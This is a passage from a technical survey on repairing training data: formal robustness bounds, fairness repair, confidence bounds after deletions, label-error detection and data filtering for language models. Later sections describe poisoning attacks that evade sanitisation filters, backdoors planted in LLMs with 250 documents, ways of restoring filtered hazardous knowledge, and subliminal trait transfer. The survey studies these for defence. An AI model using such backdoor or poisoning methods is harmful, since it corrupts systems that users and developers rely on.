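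The braking line y = bx shows how this works. Take the ten sound records with x = 1 and y = −1, and suppose that the change in speed in one of them could be anything from −3 to 1. That value becomes −1 + 2ε, and least squares gives

b = (−10 + 2ε)/10 = −1 + 0.2ε.

So b lies between −1.2 and −0.8. It is negative in every case, and the car slows down whichever value is correct.

Uncertainty in x is harder to handle because x also appears in the denominator. With several coefficients, the exact solution becomes a ratio of large polynomials, and finding its extremes is NP-hard. Zorro instead runs gradient descent on the expressions themselves. Each step multiplies uncertain data by uncertain coefficients, so the number of terms would grow exponentially. To prevent this, Zorro replaces products of unknowns with linear terms in new unknowns, and merges unknowns when there are too many. Both operations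 may enlarge the set of models but never exclude a possible one.

These enlargements can add up and make the set grow without limit, so Zhu and colleagues solve directly for a set that another step of gradient descent would leave unchanged. They split the coefficients into a fixed part, a part that depends on the uncertain data, and a box that contains the approximation errors, and they find each by solving linear equations. They prove that the resulting set contains every optimal model for ridge regression if the penalty on large coefficients is big enough for the data. If it isn't, Zorro divides the uncertain data into smaller pieces and combines the results, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

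*Quantifying Uncertainty in Models & Predictions Arising from Dirty Data* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a system called Zorro on nine records of age, income and savings, several of them incomplete. Two plausible ways of filling the gaps lead to models that predict savings of $8,100 and $7,300 for a 20-year-old who earns $90,000. Zorro computes a range of $7,000 to $8,200 for the predictions from every possible way of filling them.

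They also use insurance data on 1,338 people, with a tolerance of $250 in the predicted charges. For an 18-year-old with a body mass index of 37.29, the range of possible predictions is $590 wide, so the user shouldn't rely on the model's answer. For a 25-year-old with an index of 32.23, the range is $225 wide, which is acceptable.

In the original tests, Zhu and colleagues injected errors into the insurance data and into records of 392 cars. They counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the range of fuel consumption, or 0.8% of the range of insurance charges. When many labels were very uncertain, an earlier interval-based method certified few predictions, while Zorro certified all of them in some of those settings. Uncertain features gave wider prediction ranges than uncertain labels, mainly because they create more of the products that Zorro has to approximate.

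An engineer could also retrain on 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the data and record the lowest and highest predictions. That range is usually too narrow, since the sample may miss the worst version. Zorro's range is usually too wide, but it is better suited to a safety requirement because if the whole range satisfies the specification, so does every possible model. So far, Zorro works only for linear models.

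### Networks trained by gradient descent

Sosnin and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks the range of weights that training could reach if a limited amount of data were removed, added or altered.

Suppose a training step changes a weight by 0.1 times the average of 200 gradients, one per record, each between −1 and 1. If any four records might have been different, the average can shift by at most 4 × 2/200 = 0.04, and the weight by 0.004. In the next step, all 200 gradients are uncertain, because each depends on weights known only within a range. The method bounds those gradients to get a new range for the weights, and repeats this at each step until training ends.

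The engineer then bounds the network's output over all the remaining weights and all the relevant inputs. If the braking force is positive throughout, every network that the permitted data could have produced meets the requirement. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents an earlier version of this approach, which covers arbitrary changes to a limited number of examples and their labels.

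This is a claim about the training procedure, but it doesn't cover everything that might vary. Sosnin and colleagues assume a known initialisation, so an engineer who changes the seed has to calculate new bounds. The bounds can also become too loose to prove anything, particularly after many training steps. Sosnin and colleagues tighten them with mixed-integer programming, which takes more computing time than using simple intervals.

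Even the effect of removing one known record is hard to bound for a deep network. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) gives guarantees specific to each record, but when training includes random noise, they are complete only for ridge regression. The paper identifies non-linear training dynamics as the main obstacle to extending them to deep models.

### Conditions on the data alone

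Sometimes the engineer can state a condition on the data that makes every suitable classifier acceptable. The engineer can then repair the data without knowing the learner in advance or including a training run in the constraints. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) does this for fairness.

One of their examples is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants. Within departments, admissions slightly favoured women. Whether the data are unfair therefore depends on whether choice of department is an acceptable reason for the difference.

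In Capuchin, the user makes this decision by sorting attributes into admissible ones, such as department, and inadmissible ones, such as hobbies. Among records in the data with the same admissible attributes, the outcome must be statistically independent of the protected attribute and of all the inadmissible ones.

Suppose a department admitted 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The condition fails because the admission rate depends on sex. Deleting 50 of the admitted men leaves 10 admitted out of 50, so both groups have a 20% rate and the condition holds. Capuchin can insert records as well as delete them, and it searches for the fewest changes that satisfy the condition. Finding the fewest changes is NP-hard even for a single condition.

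If the repaired data satisfy the condition, Salimi and colleagues prove that any "reasonable classifier" trained on them is *justifiably fair*. This means that changing the protected attribute, while holding the admissible attributes fixed, would not change the probability of any outcome. The result doesn't require the user to know how the attributes influence one another, but it has several assumptions:

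- The classifier's inputs include all the admissible attributes.
- The data's probabilities fit some causal graph, even if nobody knows which one.
- The classifier's predicted probabilities are close to those in the repaired data, which is what "reasonable" means here.

The last assumption could fail if the classifier is too simple to represent the differences between departments, so the engineer still has to check the trained model. The user also has to have sorted the attributes correctly, which no calculation can check.

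The fairness guarantee extends to new people only if, for each combination of admissible attributes, their protected and inadmissible attributes have the same distribution as in the repaired data. One of Capuchin's repair methods preserves this distribution exactly, and the others preserve it only approximately.

Salimi and colleagues tested the system on 48,000 census records, with high income as the outcome, sex as the protected attribute and marital status as inadmissible. One version removed almost half of the measured discrimination while accuracy fell by 1%, but it enforced the independence condition only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a shorter account of the work, says the approximation is why accuracy was higher than when the sensitive and inadmissible attributes were dropped. In most cases the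 remaining discrimination was not statistically significant, which doesn't prove that none was left.

We can also write the truck specification as a condition on the log, which must contain at least 99 safe records for every collision. But this guarantees a safe chain only if the learner computes probabilities by counting and dividing, without adding imaginary records.

### From the log to the road

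None of these proofs can show that the log describes the road correctly. That takes statistics, and the truck log is small.

Leave out the records of continued following, and 185 encounters remain, 180 of which ended safely. For the moment, treat them as independent and typical of the road. A *95% upper bound* on the collision probability is the value at which a result with as few collisions as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. If there had been 180 safe encounters and no collisions, the bound q would satisfy

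(1 − q)¹⁸⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 0.0165.

Even 180 encounters without a collision are therefore compatible with a collision probability of 1.65%. To lower the bound to 1%, the car needs 299 encounters without a collision, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above it.

Applying the same calculation before and after the repair gives:

| Log | Collisions | Estimated collision probability | Apparent 95% upper bound |
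|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 185 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Four collisions deleted | 1 of 181 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| All collisions deleted | 0 of 180 | 0% | 1.65% |

The upper bound falls by more than half after four deletions, without any new driving data. Only the first row is a valid confidence bound, because the formula assumes that the engineer would have kept every outcome, whereas the repair deletes collisions because they are collisions. If the car had crashed in half of 360 encounters and the engineer had deleted all 180 crashes, the formula would again give 1.65%.

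Even if the repaired log is accurate, it does not support the claim about real-world safety. The chain passes with a safety probability of 0.9945, but with an upper bound of 2.6% on collisions, the true probability could be as low as 0.974.

The interval can remain valid after data is deleted. Suppose a faulty sensor recorded three of the collisions and 57 of the safe encounters, and the engineer discards all 60 records. That leaves two collisions in 125 encounters, with an upper bound of about 5%. This bound is valid if the engineer discarded the records only because of the fault, and the fault was unrelated to how dangerous the encounters were. Discarding only the sensor's three collisions would bring the bias back.

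The engineer can again compute a valid, ordinary confidence bound by using a separate test set that played no part in training, choosing the deletions or deciding when to stop. The encounters in this set must show how the car drives with the repaired controller. If 299 independent encounters all end safely, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 1%. A test plan that allows one collision needs 473 encounters for the same conclusion, and the engineer should choose between the two plans before testing. Testing complete encounters also avoids the chain's assumption that the risk stays the same however long the car has followed the truck.

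Such a test will reject many good controllers. A car with a true collision probability of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a collision. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the car is unsafe.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model that violates the specification will pass the test. Suppose an engineer produces ten repaired controllers, each with a collision probability of 1%, and tests each in 299 new encounters. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, the engineer could require each controller to complete 528 encounters without a collision. A proof, however, remains valid for the model it covers no matter how many others failed first.

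A test result also holds only for conditions like those tested. Three hundred encounters on dry motorways give little evidence about ice, and many encounters on the same morning may share weather and traffic, so they give less evidence than the same number of independent encounters. Ghosh and colleagues point out that their controller is only one part of a car's control system. A formal proof about the controller does not cover the sensors and brakes, but a road test does.

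The engineer also must not clean the test set the way the repair cleaned the training set. Anyone who removes a collision from the test as a probable sensor error is again selecting records by outcome. The rule for discarding faulty records has to be set before the test begins and apply to safe encounters as well as collisions.

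## Are the dropped points corrupt, or only inconvenient?

Data repair selects records whose deletion makes the specification hold, but it does not test whether those records are wrong. A model checker can confirm that the repaired truck chain meets its specification even if the four deleted collisions happened. Ghosh and colleagues (2016) say only that dropped points "could have noisy features or labels".

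The selection is also one-sided. If a sensor missed a real collision and logged a safe encounter, the record is wrong, but the repair keeps it because deleting it would lower x. Removing genuine errors also does not always help a model. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (Tae, Roh and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that added duplicate records to a German credit dataset. Running a program to find and merge duplicates lowered the trained model's accuracy from 62.8% to 58.5%.

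Economists use almost the same calculation to test whether a conclusion is fragile. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results of high-profile studies. Such a finding does not justify deleting those records and publishing the opposite conclusion.

### One log, two roads

Suppose first that four of the five collisions are sensor errors, in which hard braking set off the crash detector but the cars were safe. The correct counts are then 184 safe encounters and one collision, so x is 184/185, or 0.9946. The repaired chain gives 180/181, or 0.9945, so the repair has corrected the estimate almost exactly.

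Now suppose that all five cars crashed. The original estimate of 0.973 was sound, and 10,000 encounters would lead to about 270 collisions. The repaired chain predicts 55. An engineer who relies on it will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

The log contains the same 200 rows in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside information. Even in the first case, the repair doesn't identify the false records. A solver that picks one of the five tied repairs at random has a one in five chance of keeping the real collision, so if a technician uses the list of deletions to look for the sensor fault, the list will probably include at least one accurate reading.

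### Models that describe and controllers that act

If a model only describes the world, deleting records of real failures changes its forecast but not the world. For example, if weak radio links caused the failed forwards in the sensor network, deleting those records would not make the network more reliable. A controller trained to imitate recorded driving is different, because its probabilities determine what the car does. Deleting bad demonstrations can make it drive better, even if every demonstration accurately records what a driver did.

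The lane-change chain is mostly a controller. To meet the third requirement, data repair removed many drives in which the car slowed down. Ghosh and colleagues do not suggest that these drives were faulty. The drives showed behaviour that the requirement ruled out, so "unwanted" would describe them better than "corrupt".

The truck log mixes the two kinds of information, since it records both what the car does, such as following the truck, and what happens to it, such as a collision. Suppose 20 of the 200 records show an abrupt lane change, five of those 20 end in a collision, and no other manoeuvre leads to one. A controller that imitates the log makes an abrupt lane change in 10% of its decisions, and a quarter of those lane changes end in a collision.

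The smallest repair deletes four collision records. That leaves 16 abrupt lane changes among 196 records, so the controller still changes lanes abruptly in about 8% of its decisions, and a quarter of those lane changes still end in a crash. The car's real chance of eventually reaching safety rises from 0.973 to 0.978, but the chance calculated from the retrained chain is 0.9945.

To raise the real chance above 0.99, the engineer has to choose which records to delete by manoeuvre, regardless of how they ended. Deleting 14 of the 20 abrupt lane changes raises it to 0.991. But a solver that minimises the number of deletions will select the repair that deletes only four records, which leaves the car dangerous.

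### When a violation is evidence of bad data

A defender of data repair can reply that the specification is knowledge about the system. If the engineer knows that the real car meets a requirement, and a model trained on a log violates it, the log probably contains errors.

Tae and colleagues describe traditional data cleaning as enforcing constraints on the data, such as a permitted range for each value. One of their examples is a table that lists a woman's age as 300. Anyone can tell that the entry is wrong without seeing the original form, because the limit on age is a fact about people.

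"The car reaches safety with probability at least 0.99" is usually an aim, and one purpose of keeping a log is to find out whether the car achieves it. But it can also be a fact. Suppose the manufacturer has measured a collision probability of 0.5% over a very large number of earlier encounters, with the same controller on similar roads. The chance that an accurate log of 185 encounters contains five or more collisions would then be about 1 in 400.

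Suppose also that, before seeing the log, the engineer thought there was a 5% chance of a sensor fault, and that a faulty sensor would produce five or more collisions half the time. The two explanations have the following probabilities:

fault, and five or more collisions: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

no fault, and five or more collisions: 0.95 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0024

The probability of a fault is now 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0024), or about 91%. Without the earlier measurements, the engineer might have expected a collision probability of 3%. At that rate, 65% of faultless logs would contain five or more collisions, and the probability of a fault would be 4%, slightly lower than before the engineer saw the log.

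The reply therefore holds when the engineer has good evidence for the specification that comes from outside the log and applies to the same conditions. If the earlier measurements came from the same faulty sensors, or from logs that someone had already repaired, the argument is circular.

The violation also has to be large. Two collisions in 185 encounters are enough to fail the specification, since 183/185 is 0.989. A car with a true collision probability of 0.5% will have at least two collisions in 24% of error-free logs of this size. In those cases the violation is due to chance, and the repair deletes a real collision even though neither the car nor the data is at fault.

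Even strong evidence of a fault applies only to the log as a whole. Identifying which records are wrong takes evidence about individual records.

### Where the records came from

A record's *provenance* is the information about its origin, such as the device that took the reading, its firmware version and the time. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) use provenance to judge records in groups. They assume that an attacker can take over some devices but not all, so records from the same device tend to be good or bad together.

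One method trains a model on all the unverified data and another without the records from one device, then compares their accuracy on a set of verified examples. If the second model is more accurate, the method discards all the records from that device and moves on to the next. Testing records in groups makes bad data easier to notice, because one record barely changes a model while a hundred may change it a lot. It also takes far fewer training runs than testing each record separately.

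Baracaldo and colleagues compared their defence with an earlier one that tests records individually. In one simulation, each device supplied 50 records and the models had to distinguish two classes, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Tested by record | Tested by device | All bad records removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
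| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

With 10% of the devices compromised, testing by device was worse than doing nothing, probably because wrongly rejecting an uncompromised device discards all its good records. In another run, with 100 records per device, neither defence helped once half of the devices were compromised.

The method also needs many verified examples. With 1,000 training records, it needed at least 120 verified examples to do better than no defence and about 280 to come close to removing all the bad records. In a test with handwritten digits, it came close to removing them all with 150 verified examples, but the training set had only 120 examples, so an engineer could have trained on the verified digits instead.

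A second version needs no verified examples. It splits the data into a training half and an evaluation half, so a bad device contributes to both. In a small demonstration, deleting the bad records from the training half alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the better model's predictions did not match the bad records in the evaluation half. Deleting them from both halves raised the accuracy to 93% and exposed the device. Baracaldo and colleagues left a fuller test of this version to future work.

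Suppose one sensor in the truck log recorded only 20 of the 185 completed encounters but four of the five collisions. If collisions were spread over the encounters at random, the chance of that sensor recording four or more would be about 1 in 2,100. Something makes this sensor different, but it might be attached to a car that drives on an icy mountain road, so the engineer still has to test the sensor itself.

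### Labels that a model disputes

A trained model may help find wrong labels even if nobody recorded where the data came from. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) first gets a prediction for each example from a model that did not train on it. It then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class among examples with that label. An example probably belongs to another class if the model's probability for that class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one.

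Suppose the model gives images labelled "truck" an average truck probability of 0.9, and images labelled "van" an average van probability of 0.6. An image labelled "truck" with a van probability of 0.65 then counts as a likely van, because 0.65 is above the van average. An image labelled "van" with a truck probability of 0.85 doesn't count as a likely truck, because 0.85 is below the truck average.

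The method assumes that every example has one true label and that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. For example, people may label leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but they must be no more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a leopard than a sharp one.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten widely used data sets to measure how common such errors are. Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the MNIST digits to about 10% for the QuickDraw sketches.

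| Data set | Examples flagged | Errors confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet (sound recordings) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Across all ten datasets, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples they checked. Deleting every flagged image from CIFAR-10 without review would have removed about four correctly labelled images for each mislabelled one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors this method finds on CIFAR-10 do not match well with the errors people recognise.

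Some of the correct examples that the method flagged were unusual, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and an aeroplane seen from the pilot's seat. Such false alarms are especially harmful in safety data, because real accidents are unusual too.

The method can fail badly on the truck log. Suppose the label is the outcome of each of the 185 completed encounters, and nothing else in the records helps to predict it. If the model predicts each record's label after training on the other 184, it gives a collision record a 180/184 chance of being safe, or 0.978. It gives a safe record a 179/184 chance, or 0.973, which therefore becomes the threshold for "safe". All five collisions are above that threshold, so the method counts them as mislabelled even if they really happened.

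### Asking a person to check

Four proposed deletions are few enough to check against video or repair bills. Larger data sets need a shortlist first, as in trusted-item debugging. According to Northcutt and colleagues, a shortlist often cuts the number of examples for human review by as much as 90%. But reviewers make mistakes, and even when all five crowd workers agreed on a new label, it was sometimes wrong.

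The choice of records to review can also bias the result. Suppose a reviewer correctly finds that four of the five collisions were false, but the same sensor fault hid two real collisions among the safe records. The correct counts are 182 safe encounters and three collisions, so x is 0.984 and the car fails. But if the reviewer checks only the five collision records, they will find one real collision, and the car will pass. The engineer can reduce this risk by adding randomly chosen safe records to the review and not telling the reviewer which records the repair proposed to delete.

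### When someone corrupts the data on purpose

In data poisoning, an attacker chooses the bad records and can take the engineer's defences into account, whereas sensor faults and typing errors aren't designed to escape detection.

One common defence is a filter that removes unusual-looking examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. The filters stopped existing attacks, which were designed without them in mind, but failed against attacks designed to evade them. With poisoned data equal to only 3% of the clean data, the new attacks raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

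*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that filters of this kind rely on poisoned points lying far from clean ones. Koh and colleagues found that each poisoned point can look normal and that the poisoned model can fit such points well, so removing badly fitted points doesn't solve the problem either. Their results apply to linear classifiers and to an attacker who knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. They studied only automatic filters, so a human expert might still have noticed some of the poisoned points.

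Unlike these filters, data repair selects records by how they affect whether the model meets the specification, regardless of what they look like. This is an advantage because an attacker who wants the model to violate the specification can't avoid having that effect, although masking may hide each record's share of it. But if the attack targets behaviour that the specification doesn't cover, there is no violation to trigger data repair.

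*Backdoors* are an attack of this kind. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents it takes to put a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

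The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

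These backdoors were simple, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Tae and colleagues suggest that a sharp change in accuracy could help distinguish poisoned data from honest mistakes, since attackers aim to reduce accuracy. That test would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged. If the engineer discovers the trigger, the specification can cover it, but finding the poisoned documents is still hard. They averaged 1,680 tokens (short pieces of text). If all documents were that long, the largest training set would contain about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents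 would produce over 1.5 million false alarms in a search for 250 poisoned ones.

The engineer might not have to find all the poisoned documents. Since 100 were too few in these experiments, removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough to prevent the backdoor. But an engineer who doesn't know how many there were can't tell when enough have been removed.

### Training on separate parts and voting

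Some defences limit the damage without identifying the bad records. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* cites Levine and Feizi (2020) for combining several models. In one version of this defence, a fixed rule assigns each record to one of, say, 25 separate parts of the data, based only on the record's contents. The engineer trains one model on each part and uses the majority vote as the prediction.

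Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 20 braking controllers vote to brake and five vote not to, braking still wins 13 to 12 after seven of the 20 switch, so seven additions or deletions cannot change the decision. Replacing a record is a deletion plus an addition, so it may change two votes.

As the number of bad records grows, the guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data. In the worst case, 250 poisoned documents could change 250 votes, so the defence would need at least 501 separately trained models, all in agreement. Each would have only about 0.2% of the data to train on.

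Splitting the data also makes rare events harder to learn. If the engineer divides the truck log into 25 parts of eight records each, the five collisions fall into at most five parts, so at least 20 parts contain none. Almost any chain trained on a part without collisions will meet the specification. The majority vote will therefore be that the car is safe, even if all five collisions were real, and changing a few records won't alter that result.

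## Does dropping data work for large neural networks, where retraining is costly?

Dropping data can keep specialised knowledge out of a large language model, but it works less well against general behaviours. None of the experiments below searched for the fewest deletions or proved that the retrained model meets a logical specification. Only CaDO, which repairs causal-reasoning questions, uses formal checks, and it applies them to individual training examples. The other studies use test scores to evaluate the retrained model.

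### What changes with scale

In the truck example, a short formula gives the safety of the retrained chain after any deletion, so the engineer can compare repairs without retraining. Language models have no such formula. They learn to predict the next token in a text, first through *pretraining* on a huge general collection and then through *fine-tuning* on a smaller set that shapes how they answer.

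A single pretraining run is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, each run takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Retraining after every deletion, as greedy search requires, is infeasible at this scale. Developers may also discover a poor choice of data only at the end of a long run, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, and may then have to start again. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says that public research contains few such experiments because of the cost and time involved, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

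O'Brien and colleagues also had a different kind of requirement. They wanted models without knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics. Requiring a score below 30%, for example, would be a specification in a narrow sense, because a computer could check it. But the score only roughly indicates what a model has learned, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

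Engineers also choose which documents to drop differently, because estimating how each of several hundred million documents affects a test score would take a lot of compute. They usually train a classifier to recognise a subject and drop the documents it flags. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) acknowledge that a document's subject is only a proxy for its influence on the model. Some text about a subject adds little to a model's ability in it, and text that never mentions the subject can still improve that ability.

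### Removing a subject from the pretraining text

O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Their stronger filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a final training phase that used more instructive and specialised text. A weaker filter treated the pretraining text the same way, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and dropped only those classified as dangerous. These made up 4.96% of the final phase's documents, just over half of those flagged.

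The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when the answer options were hidden. Their scores also fell when the options were visible, though not as far as those of models treated after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss in tests of common sense, reading and 53 school and university subjects outside the filtered area. The two-stage filter took less than 1% as much compute as training.

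O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous text with false text. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents to contain errors, then mixed the results into the final training phase. This worked no better than deletion alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that resembled real biology was enough to help the models guess.

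Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, accuracy fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the summary reports as a 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

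This modest effect doesn't show that Anthropic's filter was worse, because the unfiltered model was already close to guessing and its score had little room to fall. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their unfiltered model until it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. Chen and colleagues identify the chosen filter by its classifier threshold, 0.939, rather than by the share of text it removed. *Open Technical Problems* says developers often omit that share when they document a model, which makes filters hard to compare.

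Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier does not always make a better filter. They scored several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. A large model given written instructions about what to flag scored best, and a small fine-tuned model came a close second. Scanning everything with the large model would have cost too much, so they used it only to check the documents the small model had flagged. This combination slightly raised the dangerous score, while the small model alone lowered it. Real pretraining documents probably differ from the test documents, which may explain the result. Without the retraining runs, the engineers would have had good reason to choose the combined filter.

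### Useful text in the documents that go

A dangerous document usually also contains harmless text, which is lost when the whole document is deleted. Rathi and Radford measured this loss by filtering individual tokens instead of documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about real weapons.

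They used two versions of token filtering. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the tokens so that the model never sees them. Both in effect apply the switch from the optimisation problem to each token rather than to each record. Similarly, if an hour-long driving log had ten bad seconds, an engineer could set the weight of those seconds to zero and keep the rest.

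Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of ability on medical text, token filtering reduced ability on biology text less than document filtering did. The largest models trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained for less time, with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

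The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging for larger models, although the largest one tested was small, at 1.8 billion parameters.

The choice between removing tokens and filtering documents also affected later training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. After token removal, the model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They attribute this to how easily a model can separate text it has trained on from text it has not. The filtered models were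 worse at telling one medical field from another, so it would be harder to make them refuse questions on infectious disease but answer those on neurology.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who holds a copy of a model can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. Earlier suppression methods typically failed within a few hundred steps.

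The test was still mild. The 305 million tokens are equal to 0.055% of the number used to train the model, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

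Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to a chosen subject. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at medical text than the filtered models, so RMU looked more thorough, but fine-tuning restored the model's ability almost at once. At the largest model size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. By this measure, document filtering was only a little more durable than RMU, while O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the methods they compared it with. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods, so the advantage of document filtering may depend heavily on the setting.

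An attacker can also supply the filtered information in the prompt, which requires no training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract came before each question. *Circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text, blocked these answers and worked well in combination with filtering. But circuit breaking alone soon lost its effect when the models were trained further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, and no defence worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

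Filtering the training set therefore guarantees little about what a system can answer if it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can find the documents can also read them, so the model gives the attacker less extra help.

### Why behaviour is harder to remove

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suggest that exact facts come from a small part of the training text, so a model can't supply them once that part is gone. Rudeness, or a readiness to help with anything, needs no exact facts and can arise from many kinds of text. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results for both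 knowledge and behaviour.

It also fits the truck log. If an engineer deletes every record of overtaking on the left, the chain will never learn that manoeuvre. Deleting a few records of careless driving does much less if most of the remaining records also show slight carelessness.

Selecting data to shape a model's behaviour is more practical during fine-tuning, because the dataset is smaller and each run takes less compute. *SEAL* (2024) treats selection as a bilevel problem. The outer problem chooses which fine-tuning examples to keep so that the tuned model stays safe, and the inner problem is the fine-tuning itself. This is similar to Ghosh and colleagues' bilevel formulation of data repair, with a safety score in place of the logical formula. SEAL outperformed several other selection methods on different models, and it worked when the share of data kept was varied over a fairly wide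 range.

To save computing time, SEAL can use a small model to learn which training examples to select, then fine-tune a large model on those examples. The engineer still has to test the large model, because a selection that works for the small model may not work for the large one.

### Traits in data that look unrelated

All these methods assume that the harmful effect comes from recognisable records. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to express a love of owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage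 points more often than before. Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

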